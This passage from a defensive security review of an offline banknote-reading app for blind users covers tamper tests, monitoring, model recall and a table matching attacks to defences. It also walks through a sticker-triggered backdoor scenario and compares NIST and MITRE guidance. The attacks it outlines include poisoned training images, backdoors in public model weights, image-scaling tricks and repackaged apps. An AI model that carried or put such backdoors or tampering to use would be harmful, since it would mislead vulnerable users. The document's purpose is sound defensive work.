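The team decides not to encrypt the model, because much of it comes from a public network. Since the app works offline, the server can require attestation only before it sends a new model.

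MITRE suggests preparing inputs and running models in the cloud to limit what attackers can reach. For this app, that would mean uploading photographs that may show the user's home or bank cards, and the app would not work in a shop with no signal. The product owner rejects the idea and records the reason.

The tester then tries four kinds of tampering on a test phone:

- changing one byte of the stored model
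- offering a correctly signed but older model
- offering a model that needs different pre-processing code
- installing a re-signed copy over the genuine app

The app must reject all three models and fall back on the one in its package. Android must reject the re-signed copy. The app also has to announce the problem aloud, because an on-screen warning is useless to most of its users. The release manager publishes only after all four attempts have failed.

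### Monitoring and recall

MITRE recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models, but logging every photograph would undo the privacy the app gains by working offline. So, with the user's consent, the team records only the answer, its confidence score, the model version, the phone model, the system version and any failed checks. A button lets users report a wrong reading and choose whether to send the photograph.

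Many wrong readings will go unreported, because a blind user may not learn of one until a shopkeeper objects. So each month the tester also installs the app store version on several phones and photographs the same set of banknotes.

The protection against old models complicates recalls. If model 7 is faulty, the server can't send model 6 again, because the app rejects older version numbers. The release manager has to sign the file from model 6 as model 8. If the model inside the app package is faulty too, the team must also publish a new version of the app.

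The team practises a recall before launch and passes if a connected test phone switches models within a day. A phone that stays offline keeps the faulty model, so the app warns the user if it has not checked for a recall in 30 days. The product owner decides when to recall a model, and the release manager carries it out.

### Which defence covers which attack

The ratings below are judgements about this app, based on the evidence for each attack and defence. "Prevents" means the attack no longer works as intended. "Detects" means the defence can reveal the attack but may miss it.

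| Attack | Tensor test | Area averaging | Origin and graph check | Tests of the 8-bit file | Signed model | App signature and attestation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pre-processing in the official app | Detects | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects |
| Saved picture that changes when shrunk | No effect | Prevents | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects |
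| Poisoned training pictures | No effect | Makes harder | Detects | Detects | No effect | No effect | Detects |
| Backdoor in the public model's weights, active before or after conversion | No effect | No effect | Makes harder | Detects | No effect | No effect | Detects |
| Backdoor branch in the public model's graph | No effect | No effect | Detects | Detects | No effect | No effect | Detects |
| Replacement of a downloaded model | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents | No effect | Detects |
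| Repackaged copy with altered pre-processing | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Makes harder | No effect |
| Repackaged copy with an altered model | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Makes harder | Makes harder | No effect |
| Adversarial sticker on a note | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects |
| Malware that controls the phone | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

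Monitoring covers the most attacks, but it works only after someone has received a wrong reading. It doesn't help with repackaged copies because the repackager can remove the reporting code.

Four defences can act earlier: the tensor test, area averaging, the signed model and tests of the 8-bit file. Together they prevent or can detect every attack on the official app except the adversarial sticker and malware. The team should add the origin and graph check, because tests of the finished file may miss a backdoor if nobody guesses the trigger. It also needs app signatures and attestation to hinder altered copies. Even with all seven defences, the app remains exposed to malware that controls the phone.

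Each defence leaves a large gap when a team uses it alone:

- The tensor test does not examine the model.
- Area averaging does not stop a visible trigger or a replaced model.
- The origin and graph check can miss a backdoor that the original publisher trained into the weights.
- Tests of the 8-bit file miss faulty pre-processing and untested triggers.
- A signed model can contain a backdoor from before the signing.
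- App signatures and attestation do not correct faults in the official app, and some people may still install an altered copy.
- Monitoring does not protect the first people affected.

### Two failures that the review could miss

Suppose the public model contains a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, and its trigger is a small striped sticker that the tester never tried. The sticker makes the model answer "fifty". The app would pass every step above, because clean notes give correct readings and all the files match.

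After release, the wrong readings would tend to have the same value and high confidence scores. They would come from many types of phone, perhaps all in the area where someone is using the stickers. Suppose the team receives 40 reports of wrong readings in a month. If errors were spread evenly over seven values, about six of the readings would be "fifty". If 25 are "fifty", the tester should look for an object that those 25 photographs share. Covering the object in each photograph and running the model again would show whether the object causes the error.

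The other failure occurs on a phone released after the review. Its camera supplies frames in a slightly different format, and the app's conversion code mixes up the colours. The tensor test passed on every phone the team had, so nobody has seen the fault.

In this case the errors would occur mostly on one phone model and be spread over several values, often with low confidence scores. The app might return "no note" for 12% of photos on that phone and 3% on others. A system update could cause the same pattern on an older phone, starting on the day of the update. The developer should repeat the tensor test on the affected phone. Recalling the model would stop the sticker backdoor if the replacement came from a different public model, but it would not correct the colours.

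### What official and industry guidance asks for

The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues, a voluntary document that mainly classifies attacks and defences, supports much of this review. It covers poisoned training data, backdoors and models from malicious suppliers, and calls protection against poisoned supplier models a critical open problem. It also warns that quantised models inherit the original's weaknesses and add new ones, and advises organisations to monitor them continuously. This review also compares the original and quantised models before release, when faults are easier to correct.

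The guide has little on pre-processing. Its index of attacks on predictive AI, the category that includes image classifiers, has no entry for altered pre-processing or image scaling. The closest match for a repackager is an attacker with "source code control", which the guide defines as changing the code of the machine-learning algorithm or its libraries and discusses mainly in connection with training. Someone who changes a rotation angle in a finished app doesn't fit this description well.

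An image-scaling attack presumably counts as evasion, the guide's term for altering an input to change the model's answer. The three most promising defences the guide lists for evasion are adversarial training, randomised smoothing (predicting from many noisy copies of the input) and formal verification. All three aim to keep the model's answer stable under small changes to its input, so they don't help against image-scaling attacks. The guide excludes design and implementation flaws that arise without an attacker, so it doesn't cover the swapped colours in the banknote app.

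MITRE's catalogue is more practical for this team because it includes DeepPayload as a case study. The case has ten steps, from searching Google Play for suitable apps to showing the trigger to a victim's camera. MITRE notes that the altered app would still have to reach victims' phones through a supply-chain compromise. The tester can ask which defence would interrupt each step. For example, nothing stops an attacker from downloading the banknote app and extracting its model, but the certificate on a repackaged copy would differ from the developer's.

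The catalogue also describes a real attack on a model's input, which protecting the model file alone would not have stopped. Two people in China hijacked the camera feed to a face-recognition system and gained access to a local government's tax system. They collected $77 million with false invoices in a scheme that began in 2018.

MITRE's advice on distributing models covers the risk of an attacker learning the pre-processing method, but not changing it. A broader recommendation from July 2026 is that organisations test the whole system, including application logic and software dependencies, and turn confirmed failures into permanent tests. That would include pre-processing, although the recommendation does not name it. Sang and colleagues observed in 2023 that work on attacks and defences for on-device models had focused mainly on the models themselves, and the NIST guide has the same emphasis.

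The team also needs general guidance, such as the mobile security standards from the non-profit OWASP, for stored data, network connections and other ordinary parts of the app. If the team offers the app in the European Union, the product owner should check which duties apply under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A team that builds its checklist from the NIST guide or MITRE's catalogue should itself add the reference-tensor and random-grey tests, and name the person who runs them for each release.
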